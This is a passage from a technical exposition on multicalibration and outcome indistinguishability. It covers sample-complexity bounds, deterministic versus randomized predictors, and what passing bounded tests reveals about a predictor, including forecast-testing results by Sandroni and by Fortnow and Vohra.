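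Calibration alone takes few examples because a constant predictor can achieve it. In the 1,000-input example, we could estimate the overall rate of 0.74 from 10,000 labels with a typical error of about 0.004. For multicalibration with a fixed number of groups k, the number of examples needed also grows only as ε⁻². The k groups cut the domain into at most 2ᵏ cells, and we can predict the average label on each cell. This takes about 2ᵏ/ε² examples, which for ε = 0.01 is already more than a million when k is 7.

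To see where ε⁻³ comes from, suppose h predicts only multiples of ε, so there are about 1/ε possible predictions. A sum of absolute values is the largest of the sums we get by choosing a plus or minus sign for each term. So instead of one test f, we have to fool a separate signed test for every choice of signs, about 2^(1/ε) of them. With n examples, we can estimate the averages of M tests at once to within about √(ln M/n). Here ln M is at most about ln|F| + 1/ε, where |F| is the number of tests in F, so we need

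n ≈ (1/ε + ln|F|)/ε².

With a million groups and ε = 0.01, ln|F| is about 14 and 1/ε is 100, so the number of possible predictions matters more than the number of groups.

This calculation concerns tests we fix before seeing the data, but the learner has to build h from the same data. An online algorithm avoids this problem by going through the examples one at a time and predicting each label before seeing it. It gives more weight to signed tests that have detected errors so far, and chooses its next prediction to counter them. Each prediction rule depends only on earlier examples, so the next example is a fair check on it. The final predictor averages all the rules.

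Earlier algorithms used other error measures. Converted to this one, their requirements are as follows, again without logarithmic factors.

| Year | Examples needed | For ε = 0.01 | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ε⁻⁷ | 10¹⁴ | Fixed |
| 2022 | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ | Randomized |
| 2023 | ε⁻⁶ | 10¹² | Fixed |
| 2025 | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ | Randomized |
| 2026 | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ | Fixed |

The first row is the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The improvement from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³ comes from bounding the errors more carefully. With 100 possible predictions, the older analysis used an error bound of about 1/√n for each one, for a total of 100/√n. But if each prediction is given to only a hundredth of the examples, its random error is about 1/(10√n). The total is then 10/√n, which reaches 0.01 at a million examples instead of 100 million.

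### A code word hidden in the labels

The proof that ε⁻³ examples are necessary uses a target g that a multicalibrated predictor has to reproduce almost exactly. The domain is a row of m equally likely inputs, where m is 1/ε up to a logarithmic factor, and g rises from left to right in steps of order 1/m.

1. At every second input, g either stays level or rises by a small extra amount, also of order 1/m. One bit of a hidden code word decides which. The code words have m/2 bits, and any two of them differ in at least about an eighth of their bits.
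2. For any prediction v, g is below v to the left of some point and above v to the right. A test that changes sign at this point prevents the errors at v from cancelling. The point depends on v, but the error measure uses the same test for every v. The proof therefore uses a family of only about log⁴ m groups, and approximates all these sign changes by combinations of them. It follows that a multicalibration error of ε limits the average distance between h and g to about ε log m.
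3. If this distance is a small enough fraction of 1/m, only one code word is consistent with h, so we can read the code word from the predictor.
4. Distinguishing two coins whose biases differ by 1/m takes about m² tosses, and there are about m coins to check. Recovering the code word therefore takes on the order of m³ examples.

With m = 100, this means about 10,000 examples for each of 100 inputs, or a million in total. Calibration alone would not need this many, because a predictor could give every input the same average. The groups rule out that predictor, so multicalibration on this target is about as hard as learning g.

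### Predictors that toss coins

The online method gives a randomized predictor, because it averages over many rules, each of which may choose its prediction at random. Two patients with identical files may therefore get different scores. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, showed that a deterministic predictor, which gives identical files the same score, also needs only about ε⁻³ examples.

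Tossing the coins once and keeping the results does not always preserve calibration. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, one with label 0 and the other with label 1. On the first, the predictor outputs 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise outputs 2/3. On the second, it does the opposite. The label is 1 in exactly a third of the cases where it outputs 1/3 and two thirds of the cases where it outputs 2/3, so it is perfectly calibrated. But once we fix the coin tosses, each input keeps one of the two predictions, and the calibration error is always at least 1/6.

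If every input is rare, fixing the tosses does little harm because the errors average out over many inputs. If an input is common, we can estimate its average label directly. But with only ε⁻³ examples, inputs with probability between about ε³ and ε are too common for the first method and too rare for the second. For ε = 0.01, these inputs have probabilities between about one in a million and one in a hundred.

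Noarov and Roth handle all inputs the same way. For each input, they use part of the data to compute a range that probably contains its true rate, and allow only predictions near that range. The more often an input occurs, the narrower its range and the less its prediction can vary, so fixing the tosses does less harm. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if we can list the groups, because it stores a running total for each group and prediction instead of a weight for each of the 2^(1/ε) choices of signs.

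Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) proved in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that randomized predictors need fewer examples than deterministic ones to achieve calibrated multiaccuracy. The table gives the number of examples required when the number of groups is a fixed power of 1/ε.

| Condition | Predictor | Examples needed | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Randomized | ε^(−5/2) | 100,000 |
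| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Fixed | ε^(−8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | Either | ε⁻³ | 1,000,000 |

Before this result, nobody had shown that calibrated multiaccuracy takes fewer examples than multicalibration. The advantage disappears for much larger classes, and when ln|F| reaches 1/ε, all three require about ε⁻³ examples.

Random rounding reduces the number of prediction values the learner needs. The learner first finds fine-grained predictions, then rounds each one up or down at random to one of m values so that its expected value stays the same. For example, it rounds 0.37 to 0.4 with probability 0.7 and to 0.3 with probability 0.3. Rounding this way leaves multiaccuracy unchanged. The inputs rounded to 0.4 include some with lower original predictions and some with higher ones, and with suitably spaced values these differences nearly cancel. The calibration error from rounding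 is then about 1/m², compared with about 1/m for rounding to the nearest value. For ε = 0.01, about ten values are enough instead of 100, so the predictor has far fewer signed tests to pass.

The algorithm for randomized predictors is efficient. The one for fixed predictors shows how many examples are enough, but may take exponential time.

### Predicting several properties

Some predictors have to describe more than an average. For example, a hospital may want to know the mean, variance and skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) of a patient's length of stay. The variance is difficult to calibrate on its own. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and the outcome is always 1 on the first and always 2 on the second. The variance is zero on each input, but if both receive the prediction 0, the outcomes with that prediction have variance 1/4. If the predictor also reports the mean,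 the two inputs receive different predictions, and the outcomes with each prediction have variance zero.

Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, studied such sequences, in which each property has a clear meaning once the earlier ones are fixed. They proved that, under some regularity conditions, about ε^(−(k + 2)) examples are necessary and sufficient for k properties, with k at least 2. The exponent grows with k because there are about ε⁻ᵏ possible combinations of predictions, instead of the 1/ε possible predictions for a single property. The mean together with the mean absolute deviation takes about ε⁻⁴ examples, which is 100 million for ε = 0.01. The mean, variance and skewness together take about ε⁻⁵, which is 10 billion for the same ε.

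### Finding a violated test is a learning problem

When F is too large to list, we can find a test that detects an error in h by relabeling the data and solving a weak agnostic learning problem. For an example with input x and label y, let r = y − h(x), and draw a new label that is 1 with probability (1 + r)/2 and 0 otherwise. The correlation of a test f with the new labels is then E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))].

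In the 1,000-input example with the constant prediction 0.74, a label of 1 stays 1 with probability 0.63, and a label of 0 becomes 1 with probability 0.13. The test for A has a correlation of 0.096 with the new labels, equal to its advantage against the predictor.

If some test has an advantage of at least τ, a (τ, β)-weak agnostic learner returns a hypothesis whose correlation with the errors is at least β. Correcting h by β times this hypothesis lowers the squared error by at least β², so by the usual argument there are at most 1/(4β²) corrections.

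Casacuberta and colleagues compare the number of calls to the learner for the three conditions.

| Condition | Calls to the learner | For τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | O(1/β²) | 400 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | O(1/β²) | 400 |
| Multicalibration | O(1/(τ²β⁴)) | 16 million |

Multicalibration takes more calls because the learner also has to find errors among inputs whose prediction is rare.

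A smaller β slows the process, but the threshold τ limits how small the error can be. A learner that works only when some test has correlation at least τ gives multiaccuracy with error τ, and Casacuberta and colleagues show that in general it cannot give an error below τ/2. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no general method turns such a learner into one that works at lower correlations.

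Turning a weak learner into an accurate one can also require more examples. Blanc and colleagues proved that for some classes, m examples are enough to reach an accuracy of 1/2 + γ on every distribution that is not concentrated on too few inputs, but reaching 99 per cent accuracy on the uniform distribution takes about m/γ² examples.

### The price of not listing the tests

Many learning methods use a stronger tool, an empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle, which takes a weighted set of labelled examples and returns the function in F that fits them best. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses about d/ε³ examples and d/ε⁶ oracle calls. Here d is the VC dimension of F, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least about 1/ε⁷ examples.

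A learner that can list the tests, or a finite set of tests that approximates them, needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples. For ε = 0.1 and d = 100, this is 11,000 examples. The oracle learner saves computing time but needs 100,000. Okoroafor proved that this difference is unavoidable when d is at least about 1/ε and at most a power of 1/ε, if the oracle learner makes only polynomially many calls to its oracle and has no other access to F.

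Checking an existing predictor can be harder than training one. Suppose the predictor takes m values. The strict sense of error allows a different test for each value, so we can measure it by calling the oracle twice per value, once for the test that best detects that the value is too low and once for the test that best detects that it is too high. This takes 2m calls. The ordinary sense requires the same test for all the values, and we do not know in advance which of them will be too high and which too low. The direct method therefore tries all 2ᵐ combinations. When m is 20, that is about a million calls instead of 40.

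No method can avoid this difficulty in general. Okoroafor proved that even approximating the ordinary error within a small constant factor is NP-hard for some classes that have a fast ERM oracle. For these classes, we can efficiently learn a multicalibrated predictor but cannot efficiently measure how far another predictor is from being multicalibrated. An auditor could instead measure the strict error. It is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low value means the ordinary error is low too, but it can be high even when the ordinary error is low.

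### Good predictors that nobody can find

Agnostic learning is also necessary for finding these predictors. We saw earlier that if h is calibrated and multiaccurate with error τ, rounding its predictions gives guesses whose correlation with the labels is within 4τ of the best in F. An efficient algorithm for finding such predictors would therefore give an efficient agnostic learner for F. The same is true of multicalibration, because it is stronger than calibration and multiaccuracy together.

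If agnostic learning is hard for F, the multicalibration theorem still guarantees a predictor that makes few calls to F, but no efficient algorithm can find one for every target. The pseudorandom function with its key built in, from the section on the regularity lemma, is an example. More labelled data doesn't help, because the difficulty is computational.

This converse holds only partly for multiaccuracy alone, because multiaccuracy guarantees useful guesses only when some test in F has correlation above 1/2 with the labels. For the pseudorandom function, the best test has correlation 1, so even multiaccuracy is hard to achieve.

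These hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. The example relies on pseudorandom functions, which exist if one-way functions do. Okoroafor's result on measuring the error relies on the assumption that efficient randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

### Multicalibration from minimizing squared error

Unlike all of these algorithms, standard neural network training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss such as the squared error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, for most network sizes, minimizing the squared error is enough to produce a multicalibrated predictor.

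The proof uses the correction step again. Let L(s) be the lowest squared error of any network of size s, and suppose a small network computes a test that may depend on both the input and the prediction. If this test has advantage β against the best network of size s, then adding β times the test to the best network's output and clipping the result gives a network of size s + t, where t accounts for the test and the extra arithmetic. The new network's squared error is at least β² lower, so L(s + t) ≤ L(s) − β².

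A drop this large cannot happen at many sizes, because L starts at 1/4 or less and never becomes negative. If we add up L(s) − L(s + t) over all sizes s, most terms cancel and the total is at most t/4, so at most t/(4β²) sizes can have a drop of β² or more. With t = 1,000 and β = 0.1, that is at most 25,000 sizes, so at least 97.5 per cent of the first million sizes have no such violation.

The network only needs to be close to the best of its size. If its squared error is within 0.01 of the minimum for that size, and adding t units would lower the minimum by at most 0.01, then no test of the allowed size has an advantage above √0.02, or about 0.14.

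The theorem gives no method for finding such a network. By the converse above, it must be hard to get this close to the minimum whenever agnostic learning of the tests is hard. Training by small adjustments may stop well short of the minimum, and a low error on the training examples does not guarantee a low error on new ones.

We can find the minimum for simpler models, such as logistic regression. If the features are the tests in F, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight of f is the average of f(x)(h(x) − y). All these derivatives are zero at the minimum, so h is exactly multiaccurate on the training data. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that standard software for regression and calibration is therefore enough for calibrated multiaccuracy, while multicalibration needs specialized code. They also cite experiments in which multicalibration needed considerably more data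 than multiaccuracy.

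## What passing every bounded test shows about a predictor

Suppose we want to know whether a predictor can compute something beyond our own reach. We can run only tests of limited size on it, and it passes them all. The regularity lemma suggests that this shows very little. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The checks are tests of size at most s that compare true labels with labels drawn from the predictor. The predictor passes if no test has an advantage above ε.
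2. For every target g, some simulator of size O(s/ε²) passes all these checks.
3. Passing therefore cannot show that a predictor has more power than a circuit of that size.

Power here means the number of gates needed to compute the predictions. For tests of up to a million gates and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 25 million gates. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork and colleagues similarly call it "futile" to try to recover the true laws of Nature from observed outcomes alone, because we can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will detect.

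The conclusion follows from the premises. But real checks may differ from those in the first premise, and the conclusion is easy to overinterpret.

### A simulator larger than the tests

The limit of O(s/ε²) is above s, so passing can show that a predictor has somewhat more power than any single test. It does show this for some target functions g, because the theorem of Blanc and colleagues on the hardcore lemma implies that every predictor that fools tests of size s for these targets needs on the order of s/ε² gates.

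This surplus is about as large as the checker's work. To detect an advantage of ε, a checker has to average a test over about 1/ε² labelled inputs. Running a test of s gates on each input takes about s/ε² gate operations, which matches the size of the simulator up to a constant factor.

A checker may also examine m labelled inputs together. If we replace the true labels with simulated ones one at a time, each replacement changes the result by at most the advantage of a test on a single input. A simulator with error ε/m therefore fools the checker up to ε and has size O(sm²/ε²).

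The supersimulators of Dwork and Tankala weaken the reply that passing shows extra power. Every target g has a simulator that fools tests larger than itself, so if the checker's tests are the right size, a predictor can pass with less power than the checker has. But that size depends on g, and there is no reason to expect a checker with a fixed number of gates to match it. At other sizes, a predictor for the hash functions from earlier sections still needs about s/n gates to pass. Supersimulators rule out only a single target whose simulators must be as large as the tests at every size.

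### Checkers who can question the predictor

In the first premise, a test takes one input with its label, and perhaps the prediction for that input. A checker who can also ask for predictions on other inputs can learn far more. With q such queries, the known upper bound on the simulator's size rises from O(s/ε²) to s · q^(O(1/ε²)). Dwork and colleagues give evidence that simulators must grow in this way.

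Their example uses cliques, which are sets of vertices all joined to each other. The inputs are graphs with d vertices, and these graphs are divided into levels. On one level the label is a bit computed from the number of triangles in the graph, on the next it is a bit computed from the number of 4-cliques, and so on.

1. The checker counts triangles directly and accepts if the label agrees with the count. True labels always pass, so the predictor's labels must nearly always pass too.
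2. To check a label on the next level, the checker uses the predictor's own answers about triangles. A 4-clique that contains the vertex v consists of v and a triangle among the neighbours of v. The checker therefore asks about the triangles in each of the d neighbourhoods, adds up the counts and divides by 4, because each 4-clique appears four times.
3. The checker gets the number of 5-cliques from counts of 4-cliques in the same way, and continues up to k-cliques.

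The full construction also recovers whole counts from one-bit answers and corrects for occasional wrong predictions. A graph with 1,000 vertices has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten vertices, but the checker needs only 1,000 counts of 9-cliques to find the number of 10-cliques. The checker's running time stays close to d³ for every k. If counting k-cliques takes time d^(αk) for some constant α, then any predictor that passes with error 1/(100k) needs nearly that much time. A similar result holds, for a much smaller ε, under the milder assumption that efficient randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

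Querying the predictor helps a checker only if the queries depend on the case under examination. Suppose a checker queries the predictor in advance, takes t bits of notes and then loses access. For each of the 2ᵗ possible sets of notes, we can build the notes into an ordinary test of the same size. A simulator that fools all these tests also fools the checker, so querying in advance adds nothing. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores should be able to query the algorithm, because a list of its past predictions supports only weaker tests.

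### Labels that are easy to check

Suppose each input is the product of two large primes, and the label is the smaller prime. A test can accept a proposed label if it lies strictly between 1 and the input and divides the input evenly. True labels always pass, so a predictor that fools this test must output one of the two primes with probability at least 1 − ε. If factoring is hard, a checker who can only multiply and divide can use this test to find a predictor that factors numbers the checker cannot.

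The theorems allow this because their bound on the simulator's size grows with 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the label's length in bits. If the factors have 1,000 bits, the bound exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is enough to try every possible factor.

The simulator's size still grows exponentially with ℓ if we treat the factor as 1,000 separate one-bit labels, each predicted from the product and the earlier bits. Each bit has a small simulator, but for the simulated bits to pass tests together, the simulator for one bit must fool tests that run the simulators for all later bits. Each simulator is then at least about 1/ε² times as large as the next.

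If the label is instead one bit of the factor, and the tests in F cannot predict that bit, the constant prediction 1/2 passes. The checker can verify a whole factor by division, but a single bit doesn't give it enough information to do this. Interactive proofs extend the idea of checking an answer without having to find it. An efficient checker can verify the answer to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory by asking a powerful but untrusted prover a series of random questions.

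### Scoring predictions against outcomes

A checker with a record of outcomes can also score the predictions just by subtracting, squaring and averaging. In the 1,000-input example, the simulator that outputs 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B passes every test in F, and so does a predictor that always outputs the true label. But the simulator has a squared error of 0.154, while the other predictor has a squared error of 0.

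The two kinds of check compare different things. Indistinguishability compares true labels with labels drawn from the same predictor. If we drew the labels from the simulator, its expected squared error would be

E[h(1 − h)] = 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.154,

the same as on the true labels. For the perfect predictor, both errors are zero. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) calls this agreement decision OI, and defines it for any collection of loss functions. *Panprediction* (2025) requires the agreement within groups as well.

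Scoring compares different predictors on the same labels. The squared error of h exceeds that of g by exactly E[(g(x) − h(x))²], so the difference in scores measures how far h is from g. For this reason, Dwork and colleagues consider it too much to ask that no test can tell g(x) from h(x) when given one of them and the real outcome, because very simple tests would then force h to be close to g.

### Calibration and sharpness

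*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) begins with the question of whether a forecast of a 25 per cent chance of rain was wrong if it rains. Calibration is a way to answer this by looking at many forecasts together. But a forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30 per cent of days can be calibrated by announcing 30 per cent every day. Such forecasts lack sharpness, because they do not separate the wet days from the dry ones.

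We can split the squared error into two parts that correspond to these two qualities. Let r(v) be the true rate of label 1 among inputs with prediction v. Then the squared error is

E[(h − r(h))²] + E[r(h)(1 − r(h))].

The first part measures miscalibration. The second is the variation that remains among inputs with the same prediction, so sharper predictions make it smaller.

| Predictor | Miscalibration | Remaining variation | Squared error |
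|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 everywhere | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| 0.8 on A, 0.5 on B | 0.006 | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 on A, 0.5 on B | 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| The true label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a predictor passes the tests in F and is calibrated, the first part is small. This requires only about as much sharpness as the tests in F could provide, which is why the simulator can pass.

A checker can also learn more from the tests when the predictions are sharp, meaning close to 0 or 1. If h is τ-calibrated, its squared error is within τ of E[h(1 − h)], which the checker can compute from the predictions alone. A calibrated predictor with only sharp predictions is therefore nearly always right. If g is hard to compute, this shows that the predictor has real computational power, which passing the tests without sharp predictions would not show. The argument requires calibration, since the majority predictor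 of Casacuberta and colleagues outputs only 0 and 1 and passes every test in its class, but is right only half the time.

A checker needs only a few outcomes to tell the two predictors in the example apart. Someone limited to F matches each label with probability at most about 0.74, so they match 20 in a row with probability at most about 0.2 per cent. The outcomes must be new, because a predictor could have stored old ones in a table.

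Scoring a predictor requires outcomes. For tomorrow's rain, that means waiting a day, but for other questions only the predictor may be able to supply an answer. A judge limited to F cannot supply the missing outcomes, because its verdicts inside a hardcore set are right only about half the time. A poor score may also be the best possible. If the labels were random, with rates of 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B, the lowest possible error would be 0.154. A checker limited to F cannot distinguish this case from the one with fixed labels, so it cannot tell whether a better predictor exists.

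### One distribution and one class of tests

The simulator in the second premise passes a class of tests fixed in advance, on average over one distribution. A more powerful predictor might keep passing where the simulator fails, so a checker might be able to expose the simulator by changing the tests or the distribution.

Choosing the tests unpredictably does not help the checker if they all have at most s gates, because F can contain every such circuit. Changing the input distribution may not help either. Suppose the checker restricts the inputs to a set S of density δ that a small circuit can recognize. For any test f, the average of f(x)(g(x) − h(x)) over S is 1/δ times the average over the whole domain with f set to zero outside S. A simulator that fools slightly larger tests with error εδ therefore fools f on every such S with error ε.

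For example, one of the predictors from the regularity lemma's correction loop output 0.7 on piece B, where only half the labels are 1. It passed with error 0.1 on the whole domain but failed on B alone. Since B has density 0.4, lowering the allowed error to 0.04 ensures that the final predictor passes on B too. This raises the loop's maximum number of corrections from 25 to 156. The argument fails when S is very small or when a more powerful party selects inputs in a way no small circuit can recognize.

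New information about the inputs is harder to anticipate. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies nearly every person but does not determine whether that person will repay a loan. A predictor may pass every test on today's files and fail once they include another measurement. We can resume the correction loop with the larger files. The usual limit, 25 corrections for ε = 0.1, applies to the total across all rounds, because each correction still lowers the squared error on the outcomes.

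The average also hides abilities that a predictor shows on only a few inputs. If a predictor agrees with a small simulator on all but 0.5 per cent of inputs, any test's advantage against the predictor is within 0.005 of its advantage against the simulator. With ε = 0.01, a test may therefore fail to detect even extraordinary accuracy on the remaining inputs.

### What a simulator's existence leaves open

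The second premise is that some simple simulator passes, but the predictor we are testing may be a different one. The function g also passes, and so does a complete table of g. The argument therefore shows only that passing does not prove a predictor is powerful. To conclude that the predictor lacks power, we would need other evidence, such as the size of its circuit.

The bound also applies only to the work of evaluating a predictor. Finding one may take far more work, as with the pseudorandom function that has a secret key built in. If F contains that function and its opposite, passing shows that whoever built the predictor had the key, some other inside information, or a lot of computing power.

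### Forecasters who know nothing

Economists and statisticians have studied a similar problem since the 1990s. A forecaster announces a probability of rain each day, and after a fixed number of days a test passes or fails the forecaster based on the forecasts and the outcomes. The goal is a test that passes forecasters who know the real probabilities and fails ignorant ones.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that no test can reliably pass experts and fail ignorant forecasters if we put no limits on computing power or on how the weather may behave. If an expert who knows the true probabilities passes a test with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

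The proof uses the min-max theorem, like the second proof of the regularity lemma. The game is between Nature, who chooses the outcomes, and the forecaster, who wants to pass the test. A forecaster who knew Nature's random strategy could pass with probability at least 1 − ε by announcing the true probabilities. By the min-max theorem, the forecaster therefore has a single random strategy that does equally well against every strategy of Nature, without knowing which one Nature is using.

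*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of such a strategy. A forecaster passes the test if the observed record was more likely under the forecasts than under a fixed benchmark. For ten days there are 1,024 possible records. The ignorant forecaster picks one at random, gives it probability zero and scales up the benchmark's probabilities for all the others. Every other record is now more likely than under the benchmark, so the forecaster fails with probability below 0.1 per cent, whatever the weather. According to *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), a test that forecasters can manipulate "has essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert".

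Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover a test that requires a squared error below, say, 0.05. If every day's weather were a fair coin flip, an expert would announce 1/2, get a squared error of 0.25 and fail. Scoring can therefore detect skill, but only by failing some experts when the process is hard for everyone to predict.

Forecast tests also differ from the distinguishers in the regularity lemma. A forecaster may pass a test more often than an expert does, but a simulator has to make each distinguisher output 1 about as often as the true labels do. As Dwork and colleagues explain, Sandroni's forecaster has to do only as well as the imaginary Nature that passes the test least often, whereas a simulator has to match the real Nature.

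### A test that requires factoring

Sandroni's forecaster may need enormous computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a simple test that demonstrates this. The test treats the outcomes as bits encoding a number m, followed by a list of prime factors.

1. If the list is not the correct factorization of m, the forecaster passes.
2. If the list is correct, the test calculates the probability that the forecasts gave to it once m had appeared. The forecaster passes if this probability is at least ε.

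An expert fails only if an event occurs whose true probability was below ε, so an expert passes with probability at least 1 − ε. An ignorant forecaster has to pass on every sequence, including those that end with the correct factors, so its forecasts must give the factors of every m a probability of at least ε. We could then factor m by drawing bits from the forecasts and checking the result, which takes about 20 attempts for ε = 0.05. The test only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime, and with suitable padding it runs in linear time. Fortnow and Vohra use interactive proofs to build a second test, which an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

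The outcomes in these tests form one long label, so the tests' power is consistent with the factor of 2^ℓ in a simulator's size. Fortnow and Vohra also show that, for any limit on forecasters' running time, a somewhat slower test accepts experts but fails every forecaster within the limit on some sequence to which those forecasters give very low probability. As with the hash functions, we fix the forecasters' power first and then choose a target that exceeds it.

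*Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) reached the opposite conclusion for simpler processes. If Nature runs in polynomial time, an ignorant polynomial-time forecaster can pass every polynomial-time test that experts pass. This result is compatible with another example of Fortnow and Vohra if Nature must compute each day's probabilities from the public record. In that example, Nature picks two large primes at random and outputs their product followed by the primes. This takes little time, yet any forecaster who passes the factoring test can factor such products on average. The example doesn't meet the condition on Nature, because Nature keeps the primes hidden and anyone working from the record alone would have to factor the product.

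### Testing with more assumptions

Tests can again separate experts from ignorant forecasters if we restrict which distributions may generate the data. Pomatto shows that such a test exists exactly when some mixture of the allowed distributions is far from each of them. The test compares the forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts from that mixture and learns from the data.

Suppose we know that the outcomes are tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and the observer initially treats every bias as equally likely. After 1,000 tosses of a nearly fair coin, a forecaster beats the observer only if the bias it announced before the tosses is within about 4 percentage points of the observed frequency. An expert's forecast will usually be that close, but a random guess will be only about 8 per cent of the time. Removing a single record, as we did earlier, no longer works because no coin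 behaves that way.

A test can also compare two forecasters on the same outcomes. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a result for the case where one of them knows the true process. Either the test identifies that forecaster, or the two make similar forecasts. The regularity lemma gives no such guarantee, because a simulator can pass every test and still be far from g on every input.

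### The claim that survives

For any fixed distribution on inputs with one-bit labels and any target g, some predictor of size O(s/ε²) passes, with error ε, every test that has at most s gates and sees one input, its label and the prediction for that input. Knowing only that a predictor passes these tests, we therefore cannot conclude that it takes more gates to compute than this small predictor, or that it is more accurate. For labels of ℓ bits, the same holds with a size bound polynomial in s, 2^ℓ and 1/ε, so the result is useful only for short labels.

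This limit applies only to one kind of evidence, and bounded checkers can still gather others. In the 1,000-input example, a predictor that passes every test in F may be able to compute every label, or it may only recognize the two pieces. A checker of the same size could find out which by scoring 20 new predictions.
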